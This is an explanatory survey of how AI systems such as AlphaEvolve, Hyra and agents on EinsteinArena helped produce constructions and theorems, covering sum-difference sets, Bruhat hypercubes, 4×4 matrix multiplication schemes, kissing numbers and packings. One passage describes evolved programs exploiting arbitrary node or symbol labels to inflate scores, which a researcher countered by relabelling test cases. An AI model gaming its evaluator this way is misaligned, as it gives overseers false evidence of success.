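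AlphaEvolve searches only for examples, so it could not lower the upper bound on the original constant. Farnamfar (2026), in *A New Record for the Katz–Tao Sum–Difference Exponent*, has since reported an upper bound of about 1.8263, compared with 11/6 from the classical argument. Another AI system, the computational mathematics engine CASPAC, produced the proofs, and separate exact checkers certified them. If the result holds up, it closes about an eighth of the gap between 1.77898 and 11/6. It does not use the distributions that AlphaEvolve found.

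### Sums and differences of sets

A related problem concerns a finite set A of whole numbers. Let A + A be the set of all sums of two members, and A − A the set of all differences. Most sets have more differences than sums, because a + b equals b + a while a − b and b − a are usually different. One exception is John Conway's set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14}, which has 26 sums and 25 differences.

Mathematicians compare such sets by dividing both counts by the size of A and taking the ratio of the logarithms. The resulting exponent for Conway's set is log(26/8)/log(25/8), or about 1.034. A classical inequality shows that the exponent is never more than 2, but nobody knew whether it could come close to 2.

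AlphaEvolve found a set with an exponent of about 1.1219. This beat the 1973 value of 1.0598 that Georgiev and colleagues used for comparison, but not the best result in the literature. Lin and Li (2026) point out in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets* that David Penman and Matthew Wells had already reached 1.1259 in 2013 with a family of explicit sets.

Lin and Li settled the question by showing that the exponent can be as close to 2 as one likes. They used the AlphaEvolve team's measure but not its set. They worked with Hyra, a research agent from Tencent, the Chinese company where Lin works. Searching from scratch, Hyra raised the exponent from about 1.14 to 1.21. The search was limited because the evaluator required a full list of the set's members, and a computer can store only so many.

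Lin and Li then let the agent describe a construction in ordinary language and argue that it works, instead of submitting a list. A fixed program can't score such an argument, so another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the proposals. After about 24 hours, Hyra had produced the construction behind the theorem. Lin and Li say they used GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements only to guide the search. They checked the proof themselves and used the same model to translate it into Lean.

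The construction starts with the six digits 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9. Modulo 12, their sums take all 12 possible values, but no two of them differ by 6. The next step uses all j-digit numbers in base 12 that contain only these digits. Modulo 12ʲ, their sums still take every value, but the share of values that are differences falls by about 3% with each additional digit. Lin and Li combine these numbers with a second pattern, which depends on a parameter s. The resulting set has more than s² times as many sums as members, but fewer than 8s times as many differences as members. Its exponent is therefore more than log(s²)/log(8s), which approaches 2 as s grows.

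A search over lists could not have reached these sets, because the first in the family with a guaranteed exponent above AlphaEvolve's, at 8/7 or about 1.143, has more than 10¹⁴² members. Progress came from replacing the evaluator with one that could score a description of a set, although this made the scores less reliable and left more for people to check.

### A permutation program that led straight to a theorem

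A theorem in *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) centres on AlphaEvolve's own construction. The paper deals with the permutation problem that Geordie Williamson, a co-author, recalled when he described having to "decompile" a program.

A permutation here is a list of the numbers 0 to n − 1 in some order. An inversion is a pair of entries in which the larger number comes first. In the Bruhat order, one permutation lies below another if a series of swaps, each increasing the number of inversions, turns the first into the second. The interval between two permutations x and y contains everything that lies between them. Some intervals are hypercubes of dimension k, which means that each of their 2ᵏ members corresponds to one combination of k independent yes-or-no choices.

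Small intervals are often hypercubes, but large ones rarely are. Among permutations of seven objects, 93% of intervals of length 3 are hypercubes, compared with 0.02% of those of length 9 and none of length 10. This might suggest that the largest hypercube's dimension grows only in proportion to n.

The researchers searched for pairs x and y with a large d-invariant, a number that a computer can calculate quickly and equals the dimension when the interval between x and y is a hypercube. By hand, they had found pairs with a d-invariant of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n. They wanted to know whether a larger value was possible.

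They tried FunSearch first, at a total cost of about $10. A program evolved for n = 11 scored 17, which equals 2n − 5, but it scored only 13 for n = 13. A new run starting from this program quickly reached 21 for n = 13 by changing only the start of one range of numbers, from n/3 to n/4, so they tried other starting points by hand. Always starting at 3 appeared to give 2n − 5 for every n, which was no better than what they already had.

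AlphaEvolve was scored on its average performance over all n from 10 to 50. The prompt included the best known values and an instruction to find a general construction instead of using a search. After several hours, the scores were above 2n − 5 for most n but still seemed to grow linearly. After a night, they were growing faster than linearly. The run evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs and would have cost about $70 at public prices.

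The winning program was long, and most of it did nothing. The researchers believe one search routine almost never ran, and another part selected from many recursive constructions but always ended with the same one. But the program's scores followed a simple pattern. Going from n to 2n doubled the score and added n, so for n = 2ᵐ the score was m × 2ᵐ⁻¹. For n = 32 this is 80, compared with 60 from the construction made by hand.

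When Ellenberg and colleagues read the relevant part of the code, they found a short description for n = 2ᵐ. The permutation x maps each position to the number obtained by reversing its m binary digits. For n = 8, this gives 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. For example, position 1 is 001 in binary, which reverses to 100, or 4. The permutation y is the same list backwards.

The researchers had already found this pair for n = 8 themselves, but they had not noticed the binary pattern from that one example. They noticed it when they saw a program that computed the permutation for any number of binary digits. Within a few days, they proved that the interval between x and y is a hypercube of dimension m × 2ᵐ⁻¹ for every m. There are too few permutations for a hypercube of dimension greater than m × 2ᵐ, so the result is within a factor of 2 of the best possible.

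The proof depends on a simple test for membership in the interval. A permutation can be drawn as a square grid with one mark in each row and column. It belongs to the interval exactly when, for every possible rectangle shape, dividing the grid into equal rectangles of 2ᵐ squares puts one mark in each rectangle. For n = 4, the test only requires one mark in each quarter of the grid, and 16 of the 24 permutations pass.

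The yes-or-no choices come from joining two neighbouring rectangles into a block with two marks, where the line through the marks slopes either up or down. There are m × 2ᵐ⁻¹ such blocks. Swapping the two marks in one block reverses its slope without changing any other block's slope, so the choices are independent. All the blocks slope one way in x and the other way in y. This argument explains the hypercube as well as proving that it exists, because it shows that each block's slope is one of the hypercube's dimensions.

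Specialists in numerical integration already used these permutations to spread sample points evenly over a square, but they had not noticed the connection with the Bruhat order. The researchers searched AlphaEvolve's logs and found mentions of reversing binary digits, but no mention of the literature on evenly spread points.

The logs also showed that the search had nearly lost the idea. Some earlier programs computed exactly the right permutations for powers of 2 but did very badly at other sizes, so their average scores were low and they had no successful descendants. AlphaEvolve later found the pattern again in a program that worked at every size. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest instead giving a program credit at each size for its best result at that size or any smaller one, since the largest possible d-invariant never falls as n grows. The early programs would then have scored well.

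The result also matters for certain geometric spaces that correspond to pairs of permutations. For these spaces, the d-invariant counts the frozen variables. Mathematicians once thought this count could not exceed n − 1, but the new family shows that it can grow like n log n. The authors contrast their result with the 512-vector cap set. They still have no satisfying explanation for why that set is so large, and they think there may not be one. Their own problem had a much smaller literature, so there was more room for a simple construction that nobody had noticed.

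### Searching for small corrections

AlphaEvolve has also produced output that no one has yet turned into a theorem. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) used it on three famous conjectures. For each, the evolved program had to transform or repair an object in small steps, and the aim was to find out which steps are enough.

- The graph reconstruction conjecture says that one can recover any network with at least three nodes from the collection of smaller networks that result from deleting one node at a time. The difficulty is that the smaller networks come without labels. Bérczi tested programs that rebuild the original for two classes of network.
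- The Alon–Tarsi conjecture concerns Latin squares, which are n × n grids in which every row and column contains each of n symbols once. Each square counts as even or odd according to the permutations in its rows and columns. The conjecture says that for even n, the numbers of even and odd squares are different.
- Rota's basis conjecture starts with n bases of an n-dimensional space, each a set of n independent vectors. It says that one can write them as the rows of a grid, in a suitable order, so that every column is also a basis.

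The Alon–Tarsi experiments show most clearly how a program could lead to a proof. For odd n, swapping two rows turns every even square into an odd one and vice versa, so the two kinds pair off exactly, but for even n the swap leaves the parity unchanged. AlphaEvolve looked for another small change that would pair most even squares with odd ones. The leftover squares would then account for the whole difference between the two counts, so proving that they do not cancel would prove the conjecture.

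Bérczi states that the paper aims to produce explicit algorithms and conjectures, and leaves proofs to traditional methods. Tao's work on Nikodym sets divided the labour in a similar way, but here people have yet to supply the proofs. These conjectures are also much harder targets than the Bruhat problem, since specialists have failed to settle them for decades, while few people had looked for large hypercubes.

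People did much of the work in designing the tests. Each problem took about ten runs, lasting from a few hours to two days, and Bérczi used the time between runs to close loopholes in the scoring. A program could exploit the arbitrary labels on nodes or symbols, so the evaluator typically relabelled each test case at random several times and counted only the worst result, or something close to it. For Rota's conjecture, complete success was so rare that programs also received credit for each correct column.

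### What the successful cases share

In the three projects where people turned AlphaEvolve's output into a new theorem, the system had to handle many versions of a problem at once. It built Nikodym sets for many values of q, distributions for hundreds of sets of coefficients, and permutations for 41 sizes, which gave people a pattern to look at. By contrast, the search for a set with many sums and few differences returned a single finite set, and the eventual theorem did not use it. Many versions make it easier to tell a general rule from a coincidence, but they do not guarantee a theorem, as the sum-product problem showed.

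In all three cases, people also discarded much of what the system returned. Tao replaced the surfaces, the arithmetic Kakeya theorem kept only the general shape of the distributions, and the Bruhat paper ignored most of the code. Knowing what to keep took expertise. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve "has always performed much better" for users who were experts in the problem. They explain that it tries to get as much as possible out of the prompt's advice while keeping the gist of it, so good advice leads to good constructions. They also got better at prompting with practice, and they credit their best results to combining human expertise with computation.

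This is the judgement of experienced users, and the team's controlled comparisons did not test it. The hint experiment comes closest to a test, since one piece of expert knowledge changed the outcome. Guidance may also have mattered in Lin and Li's comparison, where OpenAI's coding agent Codex reached an exponent of 1.1121 with GPT-5.4, and 1.2851 with GPT-5.5 and human guidance. But the model also changed, so the two effects can't be separated. Bérczi, a geometer, describes his three problems as partly outside his comfort zone, but their difficulty alone could explain why they have not led to proofs.

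Expert knowledge was at least as important after the search. Ihringer recognised the planar Nikodym set as a known construction, and Lin and Li found the 2013 family that already beat AlphaEvolve's set of sums and differences. Both facts affected the value of the results, although neither would have changed any program's score.

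## Does anyone know why the new matrix-multiplication schemes work?

In the earlier cases, someone had to find the rule that turned one object into an infinite family. Matrix multiplication needs no such step, because a recipe for one small size gives an algorithm for every size. AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, was therefore already a general algorithm. People have since found many of its symmetries and rewritten it without complex numbers, but no published work derives it from a principle.

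### Strassen's seven multiplications

The product of two 2 × 2 matrices A and B has four entries, and each is a sum of two products. For example, the top left entry is a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁. The usual method therefore takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed that these seven are enough:

- p₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
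- p₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)

The top row of the product is p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂ and p₁ + p₂. The bottom row is p₃ + p₆ and p₁ + p₅ + p₇ − p₃.

Multiplying out the brackets proves this. For example, p₁ + p₂ is a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. The two middle terms cancel and leave a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the correct top right entry. The other three entries work out the same way. The proof is complete, but it doesn't show why these seven products exist or how anyone would think of them.

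A recipe like this is a multiplication scheme, and the number of multiplications is its rank.

### Why one small scheme works for every size

In Strassen's formulas, the factor from A always comes before the factor from B, and the proof never swaps them. The entries can therefore be matrices themselves, even though order matters when multiplying matrices. To multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, one cuts each into four 2 × 2 blocks and applies the scheme to the blocks. This takes seven block products of seven multiplications each, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64.

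Repeating this k times multiplies matrices of size n = 2ᵏ using 7ᵏ = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.807 multiplications. Each round also needs 18 additions of blocks, but adding matrices takes few enough operations that the exponent doesn't change. For other sizes, one can pad the matrices with zeros.

A scheme for m × m matrices with r multiplications gives the exponent log_m r. AlphaEvolve's scheme gives log₄ 48, or about 2.792. For two matrices of size 1,024, the usual method takes about 1,074 million multiplications, Strassen's scheme takes 282 million, and AlphaEvolve's takes 255 million.

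Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, explained in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that it is hard for a person to think of the best algorithm for 100 × 100 matrices, but a fast algorithm for small matrices, applied recursively, also gives a fast one for larger ones. The product rule for cap sets similarly turns one cap set into a bound for all dimensions. Neither method requires understanding the initial scheme or cap set. But recursion only reuses the same scheme, so it doesn't show whether 5 × 5 or 6 × 6 matrices have equally good schemes of their own.

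Other methods reached much lower exponents long ago. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd got below 2.376 in 1990, and three decades of further work changed only the third decimal place. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the record from 2.371339 to 2.371177, partly by using AlphaEvolve to refine an optimisation algorithm. Two months later, OpenAI released a proof by one of its AI models that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. A 4 × 4 scheme would need 22 or fewer multiplications to match that bound.

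### How AlphaEvolve found the scheme

AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system that searched for multiplication schemes, had found one for 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications. But Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* explains that this scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2. For complex numbers, Google DeepMind says the best earlier count was 49, which comes from using Strassen's scheme twice.

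AlphaEvolve wrote a program that then found the new scheme. It started from a minimal code skeleton and evolved a gradient-based optimiser, which adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce an error. This took 15 rounds of changes to parts including the optimiser's starting values and its measure of error. As in search mode, the readable program is a method of searching and doesn't describe the object it found.

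The scheme is a list of coefficients. Each of its 48 products has 16 coefficients for the entries of A, 16 for the entries of B, and 16 for how much the product contributes to each entry of the answer. That makes 2,304 coefficients, some of which involve the imaginary unit i.

To check the list, a computer multiplies everything out. There are 256 ways to pair an entry of A with an entry of B, and each pair must have the right coefficient in each of the 16 entries of the answer, which gives 4,096 equations. In 64 of them the coefficients must combine to 1, and in the rest to 0. If all the equations hold, the scheme is correct for every pair of 4 × 4 matrices. The check is exact, but it tests each equation separately and doesn't explain why they can all hold with only 48 products.

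The number 48 was not new in itself. Winograd had a method that uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The product x₁x₂ depends only on a row of A and y₁y₂ only on a column of B, so one can calculate them once and reuse them. For 4 × 4 matrices this takes 32 + 8 + 8 = 48 multiplications. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for mathematical software, notes that Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970 and that Andreas Rosowski later removed the divisions from Waksman's method. But the identity requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂, which is true for numbers but generally not for blocks, so these methods can't replace Strassen's in the recursion. AlphaEvolve's scheme can replace it because it never swaps the factors.

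### What people found in the coefficients

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic published the most detailed analysis, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), within weeks of the announcement. They mainly asked whether the scheme needs complex numbers. In a footnote, they mention that someone had announced a similar result before AlphaEvolve.

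They used a standard way of writing schemes that brings in a third matrix, C. The trace of a matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries. tr(ABC) is a sum in which each entry of C is multiplied by one entry of AB. A scheme with 48 multiplications is therefore the same thing as a formula for tr(ABC) with 48 terms, each the product of a combination of A's entries, a combination of B's and a combination of C's.

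This makes it easy to produce new schemes from old ones. For any invertible matrices U, V and W, we can replace A with U⁻¹AV, B with V⁻¹BW, and C with W⁻¹CU. The product ABC becomes U⁻¹ABCU, which has the same trace, so the formula still gives tr(ABC) but with different coefficients. Every scheme therefore has infinitely many equivalent versions with the same number of multiplications.

Dumas and colleagues used the scheme's symmetries to find a version without complex numbers. These symmetries are changes of coordinates that shuffle the scheme's 48 products but leave the scheme as a whole unchanged. The team worked with 32 of the 64 known symmetries. These 32 symmetries split the products into a set of 16 and a set of 32, and they can turn any product into any other in the same set. One product from each set is enough to generate the whole scheme, so two products and four basic symmetries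 can replace the list of 2,304 coefficients.

This made the search for a simpler version much easier, because the team only had to find a change of coordinates that made two products and four symmetries rational, rather than check all 48 products. They found one, and the resulting scheme works in any number system that allows division by 2. The same approach removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix, which uses 63 multiplications where the previous best used 66.

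Later papers have looked for more practical versions. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, from March 2026, is about numerical accuracy. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 624 non-zero coefficients, compared with 960 in the first rational one. Its table of coefficients for A is the same as its table for B, apart from the order of the rows and columns and some signs, which suggests there is more structure to find.

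The analysis by Dumas and colleagues also shows how the scheme relates to Strassen's. In each product, the 16 coefficients for A form a 4 × 4 table, and no change of coordinates alters the number of independent rows in it. In both schemes, the tables for B and C have the same number of independent rows as the table for A.

| Independent rows in each table | Strassen's scheme used twice | AlphaEvolve's scheme |
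|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 product | none |
| 2 | 12 products | 16 products |
| 1 | 36 products | 32 products |
| Total | 49 | 48 |

So AlphaEvolve's scheme is not just Strassen's with a redundant product removed and the coordinates changed. If it were, two of the numbers in each column would match and the third would differ by one. An explanation of why Strassen's scheme works therefore can't explain AlphaEvolve's without further work.

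The symmetries provide a much simpler description of the scheme, but they don't explain why it works. The team extracted them from a scheme that already existed, and they write that the "structural origins" of symmetry groups like this one "remain unclear". A derivation would instead start from the group and show why two products with the right properties must exist.

### How long Strassen's scheme waited

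Strassen's scheme now has a derivation of this kind, found 47 years after the scheme itself. Grochow and Moore recovered its seven products from symmetry in *Matrix multiplication algorithms from group orbits* (2016) and returned to the subject in *Designing Strassen's algorithm* (2017). For 2 × 2 matrices, the argument needs little more than an equilateral triangle.

Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the arrows of length 1 from the centre of the triangle to its corners. They add up to zero. Also, for any two arrows u and v, adding up (u·wᵢ)(wᵢ·v) over the three corners gives 3/2 times u·v. Write A(u, v) for the number u·Av, which is a combination of the entries of A, and do the same for B and C. Now add up

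A(wᵢ, wⱼ − wᵢ) × B(wⱼ, wₖ − wⱼ) × C(wₖ, wᵢ − wₖ)

over all 27 choices of the corners i, j and k. If any two of the corners are the same, one of the factors is zero. Only the six choices with three different corners are left.

One can also calculate the sum by splitting each difference into its two parts, which gives eight separate sums. In six of these, one of the corners appears only once, and adding up over that corner gives zero. The other two are 27/8 times tr(ABC) and −27/8 times tr(A)tr(B)tr(C). Rearranging gives

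tr(ABC) = tr(A)tr(B)tr(C) + 8/27 × (the sum of the six products).

The right-hand side has seven terms, so the scheme uses seven multiplications, one that treats all directions alike and one for each of the six orderings of the triangle's corners. Dumas and colleagues quote an older theorem that all schemes with seven multiplications for 2 × 2 matrices are equivalent, so this is Strassen's scheme in different coordinates. In *Strassen's 2x2 matrix multiplication algorithm*, Ikenmeyer and Lysikov (2017) took this uniqueness as a sign that the scheme should have a description without coordinates.

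The argument also extends to n × n matrices. Replacing the triangle with n + 1 arrows that point to the corners of a regular simplex (a tetrahedron when n = 3) gives a scheme with n³ − n + 1 multiplications. But these schemes aren't the best for n larger than 2. For 3 × 3 matrices the formula gives 25 multiplications, while a scheme by Julian Laderman uses 23. For 4 × 4 matrices it gives 61, far more than 48.

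Strassen's scheme was already partly understood before 2016. Ikenmeyer and Lysikov mention many other descriptions and proofs, and Grochow and Moore's work generalises an earlier construction by Michael Clausen. People are still looking for new derivations, as the title of *Strassen 2×2 Matrix Multiplication from a 3-dimensional Volume Form* (2025) shows.

AlphaEvolve's scheme has no such derivation yet, but it dates only from May 2025, so the lack of one isn't strong evidence that none exists. A better record might not provide an explanation either. Epoch AI lists finding a scheme with fewer than 48 multiplications as an open problem, but warns that more computing power alone might solve it, "yielding no mathematical insight".

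### A lower exponent that came with a reason

Mathematicians understood OpenAI's bound of 9/4 much sooner, because the AI model had produced a proof instead of a list of coefficients. Within about a month, several researchers had rewritten the proof and identified its main ideas.

*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) traces the central idea back to a difficulty Strassen met in 1987, when he was studying an efficient calculation made up of several small matrix products. Combining them into one large product would have given a very good bound, but the same index counted rows in some of them and columns in others, so they didn't fit together. Later work got around this but gave up part of the possible gain. Li extracted a general result, which he calls the untwisting lemma, from OpenAI's papers. By this lemma, the parts can be combined if one takes many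 copies of the calculation, and the extra work becomes negligible. Applying the lemma to Strassen's 1987 calculation lowers the upper bound on the exponent from 2.479 to 2.322, which already beats the record from August 2026.

OpenAI's proof gets from there to 9/4 by multiplying polynomials. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) shows where the saving comes from. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by six others, P₁ to P₆, and all of them have three coefficients. It is enough to multiply A by the five differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, and so on up to P₅ − zP₆. If we multiply these five products by 1, z, z², z³ and z⁴ respectively and add them, the middle terms cancel, leaving AP₁ − z⁵AP₆. AP₁ only has powers of z from 0 to 4, and z⁵AP₆ starts at power 5, so we can read off AP₁. The first of the five products then gives AP₂, the second gives AP₃, and so on.

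This saves one multiplication, but each difference has four coefficients instead of three, which cancels the gain. Eight differences and nine polynomials give a net saving. Three unused powers of z then separate the two remaining parts, and part of a tenth product fits in this gap. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and eventually arrives at an ordinary scheme that, like Strassen's, can be applied to blocks. Its exponent can be arbitrarily close to 9/4, but it would be useless in practice because the constants are enormous.

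*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains why the method stops at 9/4. It proves that no combination of the original proof's ingredients under its rules gives a lower exponent. It also extends the result to every number system in which one can divide.

*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a much stronger claim, which OpenAI made on 24 November 2026. According to a 111-page preprint, no method that calculates every entry of the product exactly, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, can have an exponent below 9/4. Together with the earlier bound, this would make the exponent exactly 9/4, where many researchers had expected 2. A Lean proof covers part of the result, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026)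 reports that an independent rebuild of that proof succeeded. However, the preprint had not been peer reviewed by early December. *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff) reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2, so at least one of the two claims must be wrong.

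## Which packings and other record objects have resisted explanation?

OpenAI's bound on matrix multiplication came with a proof that people could study, but many other records are only tables of decimal numbers. AlphaEvolve usually found such objects in search mode, so its code doesn't describe them either. Some of these tables turned out to have a simple structure, and search systems improved on others before anyone explained them. Nobody knows whether there is anything to explain in the rest.

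### Circles in a box

Two AlphaEvolve records are for packing circles of any size, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.635983085 for 26 circles in a square of side 1, and 2.365832133 for 21 circles in a rectangle with a perimeter of 4.

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open problems, download each other's best solutions and discuss them. By May 2026, agents there had raised the total for the rectangle to 2.365832255 but had not beaten the total for the square.

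The square packing is a list of 78 numbers, with two coordinates and a radius for each circle. If every small change to the packing breaks a rule or lowers the total, a diagram of which circles touch each other and the walls can replace the decimals. Such a packing must have at least 78 contacts, counting those with the walls. With fewer, you could change the 78 numbers slightly in some direction, or in exactly the opposite direction, without causing an overlap, and the total can't fall in both directions. The contacts therefore supply enough equations to fix all the numbers. But the diagram doesn't explain why this pattern of contacts is better than others, and it gives no rule for packing 27 circles.

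The improvement for the rectangle is about 0.0000001. The agents probably refined AlphaEvolve's arrangement instead of finding a different one, although one would have to compare the two contact diagrams to be sure. They made a similar gain for 50 points on a sphere, raising the smallest distance between any two from 0.5134719 to 0.5134721.

### Dimension 11, from 593 spheres to 604

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve's arrangement has 593. If the spheres have radius 1, a list of vectors of length 2, from the centre of the central sphere to the centres of the others, describes an arrangement. Two outer spheres don't overlap if the inner product of their vectors, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is at most 2.

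| Spheres in dimension 11 | Found by | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 592 | Mikhail Ganzhinov, 2022 | search among highly symmetric arrangements |
| 593 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | numerical search |
| 594 | EinsteinArena agents, 2026 | numerical search, then rounding to an exact arrangement |
| 604 | EinsteinArena agents, 2026 | explicit formula |

AlphaEvolve's evaluator added up all the overlaps between spheres. According to Georgiev and colleagues, if the total is below about 10⁻²⁰, a simple argument shows that an exact arrangement exists nearby. That proves the bound without revealing any structure, and later papers on kissing numbers mention the 593 spheres only as a record. Ganzhinov already considered the bound weak, saying in HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, a news item from a Finnish research institute, that it could go "well beyond 600".

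The agents on EinsteinArena started with 594 spheres that overlapped slightly. One agent found a better way to reduce the overlaps, which cut the total error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It then noticed that most inner products were close to simple whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1, and rounding them gave an exact arrangement. The same method worked up to 600 spheres, and all the arrangements from 594 to 600 had 496 vectors in common. An agent kept those vectors and looked for additions with coordinates that were not whole numbers, which led to an arrangement of 604 spheres.

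Bianchi and colleagues give a complete description of the result. Number the coordinates from 0 to 10 and divide the first eight into four pairs. In the last three coordinates, take the directions u₁ = (2, 1, 2)/3, u₂ = (2, −2, −1)/3 and u₃ = (1, 2, −2)/3, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The arrangement consists of

- 16 vectors with a single non-zero entry, ±2, in one of the first eight coordinates;
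- 480 vectors with four entries of ±1, in one of 30 permitted sets of positions, where six of the sets combine two pairs and the other 24 contain one position from each of three pairs and one of the last three coordinates;
- 96 vectors with ±1 in both positions of a pair, plus or minus √2 times one of the directions u₁, u₂ and u₃;
- 12 vectors of the form √2(±uᵢ ± uⱼ), where uᵢ and uⱼ are different directions.

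The tilted directions keep the spheres from overlapping, as a short calculation shows. The tilt matters for the inner product of a vector from the group of 96 with one from the group of 480 that uses one of the last three coordinates. Among the first eight coordinates, there is at most one where both vectors are non-zero, and it contributes at most 1. The last three coordinates contribute at most √2 × 2/3, or about 0.94, because no entry of u₁, u₂ or u₃ is larger than 2/3. The total is below 2, so the spheres don't overlap. If the three directions ran along the coordinate axes, the total could reach 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The other cases are easier, since no two of the 30 sets share more than two positions.

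The 604 spheres therefore have a short description and a proof that a person can follow, although the upper bound is still 868 and nobody has derived an infinite family from them. This also makes the 593 spheres less interesting to explain. They were far from the best possible arrangement, so their irregularity may have more to do with where AlphaEvolve's search got stuck than with dimension 11.

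### Where the 841st sphere fits

The record kissing number in dimension 12 had been 840 since 1971. Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun found an arrangement of 841 with a standard numerical optimiser (*Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12*, 2026). They didn't use an AI system like AlphaEvolve, but their result was also just a file of coordinates.

Most known arrangements of 840 spheres consist of two blocks of 60 and another 720 that connect them. Takhanov and colleagues kept the 720 fixed and found that the blocks could vary continuously, which gives infinitely many different arrangements of 840. They used this freedom to choose starting points for the optimiser instead of starting at random.

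Three months later, Takhanov (2026), in *A quaternionic construction behind 841-point kissing arrangement in R^12*, explained much of the structure. Takhanov split the 12 coordinates into three groups of four and treated each group as a quaternion, a kind of four-dimensional number that can be multiplied. A set of 24 quaternions called the 24-cell gives the best possible kissing arrangement in dimension 4. Takhanov placed one 24-cell in each group and added two families of 384 points that use all three groups, for a total of 840 points.

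To compare this with the numerical file, he set aside one unusual point and rotated the new arrangement to match the other 840 as closely as possible. On a sphere of radius 1, the typical distance between matched points was only 0.076 for 816 of them and 0.551 for the other 24, which were exactly the 24-cell in the third group. One reason is that each point in the two large families has a quarter of its squared length in the third group of coordinates, compared with an average of three eighths in each of the others. That leaves more space in the third group, where the points of the 24-cell can move to make room for one more.

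Takhanov calls the complexity of the coordinate file "largely superficial". His description is convincing, but it is not a complete proof. He notes that the extra space is not enough by itself, because the 816 points also have to shift slightly, but he gives no formula for the shifts. The evidence that 841 spheres fit is still a computer check of the coordinates.

### Higher dimensions usually start from structure

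Arrangements in higher dimensions can have millions of points, so it helps to start with a lattice, a regular grid that fills the space. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, used an AI research system called Qiushi Engine to raise the lower bounds on the kissing number in 19 of the dimensions between 25 and 55. They give a geometric explanation for each improvement. In dimension 25, for example, the system moved a layer of 552 points without changing the distances within it. This made room for one more point, raising the record from 197,579 to 197,580.

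Other records are built from parts that have a mathematical explanation, but a search chose which parts to use. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) begins with a 48-dimensional lattice and a special set of lines through it. Copies of this set in different positions can each contribute points, but points that copies share count only once. A greedy procedure and a local search selected the copies from pools of up to 4,000. A general argument can explain why any such selection gives a valid arrangement, but there may be no explanation for the particular selection except that it was the best the search found.

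People also continue to set records themselves. *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions* (2026) gives an explicit arrangement of 11,948 points. Its author used ChatGPT to explore proof strategies and then verified all the mathematics independently.

### A formula that lost to irregular functions

In the autocorrelation problem, one chooses a probability distribution on an interval of length 1/2 and adds two numbers drawn independently from it. The sum has its own distribution on an interval of length 1, and the aim is to make the peak of that distribution as low as possible. The peak is at least 1 because the average height is 1.

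Mathematicians once conjectured that the best choice was an explicit formula, which gives a probability density of 1/√(2y) at distance y from the left end of the interval. Let s be the distance of the sum from the left end of its own interval. For s up to 1/2, the density of the sum is half the integral of 1/√(y(s − y)) for y from 0 to s. That integral is π for every such s, so the density stays at π/2 over the first half of the sum's range and falls to zero over the second half.

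This fully explains why the formula gives π/2, but a step function that is constant on each of only ten equal parts of the interval does better than the formula.

| Function | Height of the peak |
|---|---|
| Explicit formula | 1.5708 |
| Best step function before AlphaEvolve | 1.50992 |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.5032 |
| TTT-Discover, another AI system | 1.5028629 |
| EinsteinArena agents | 1.5028609 |

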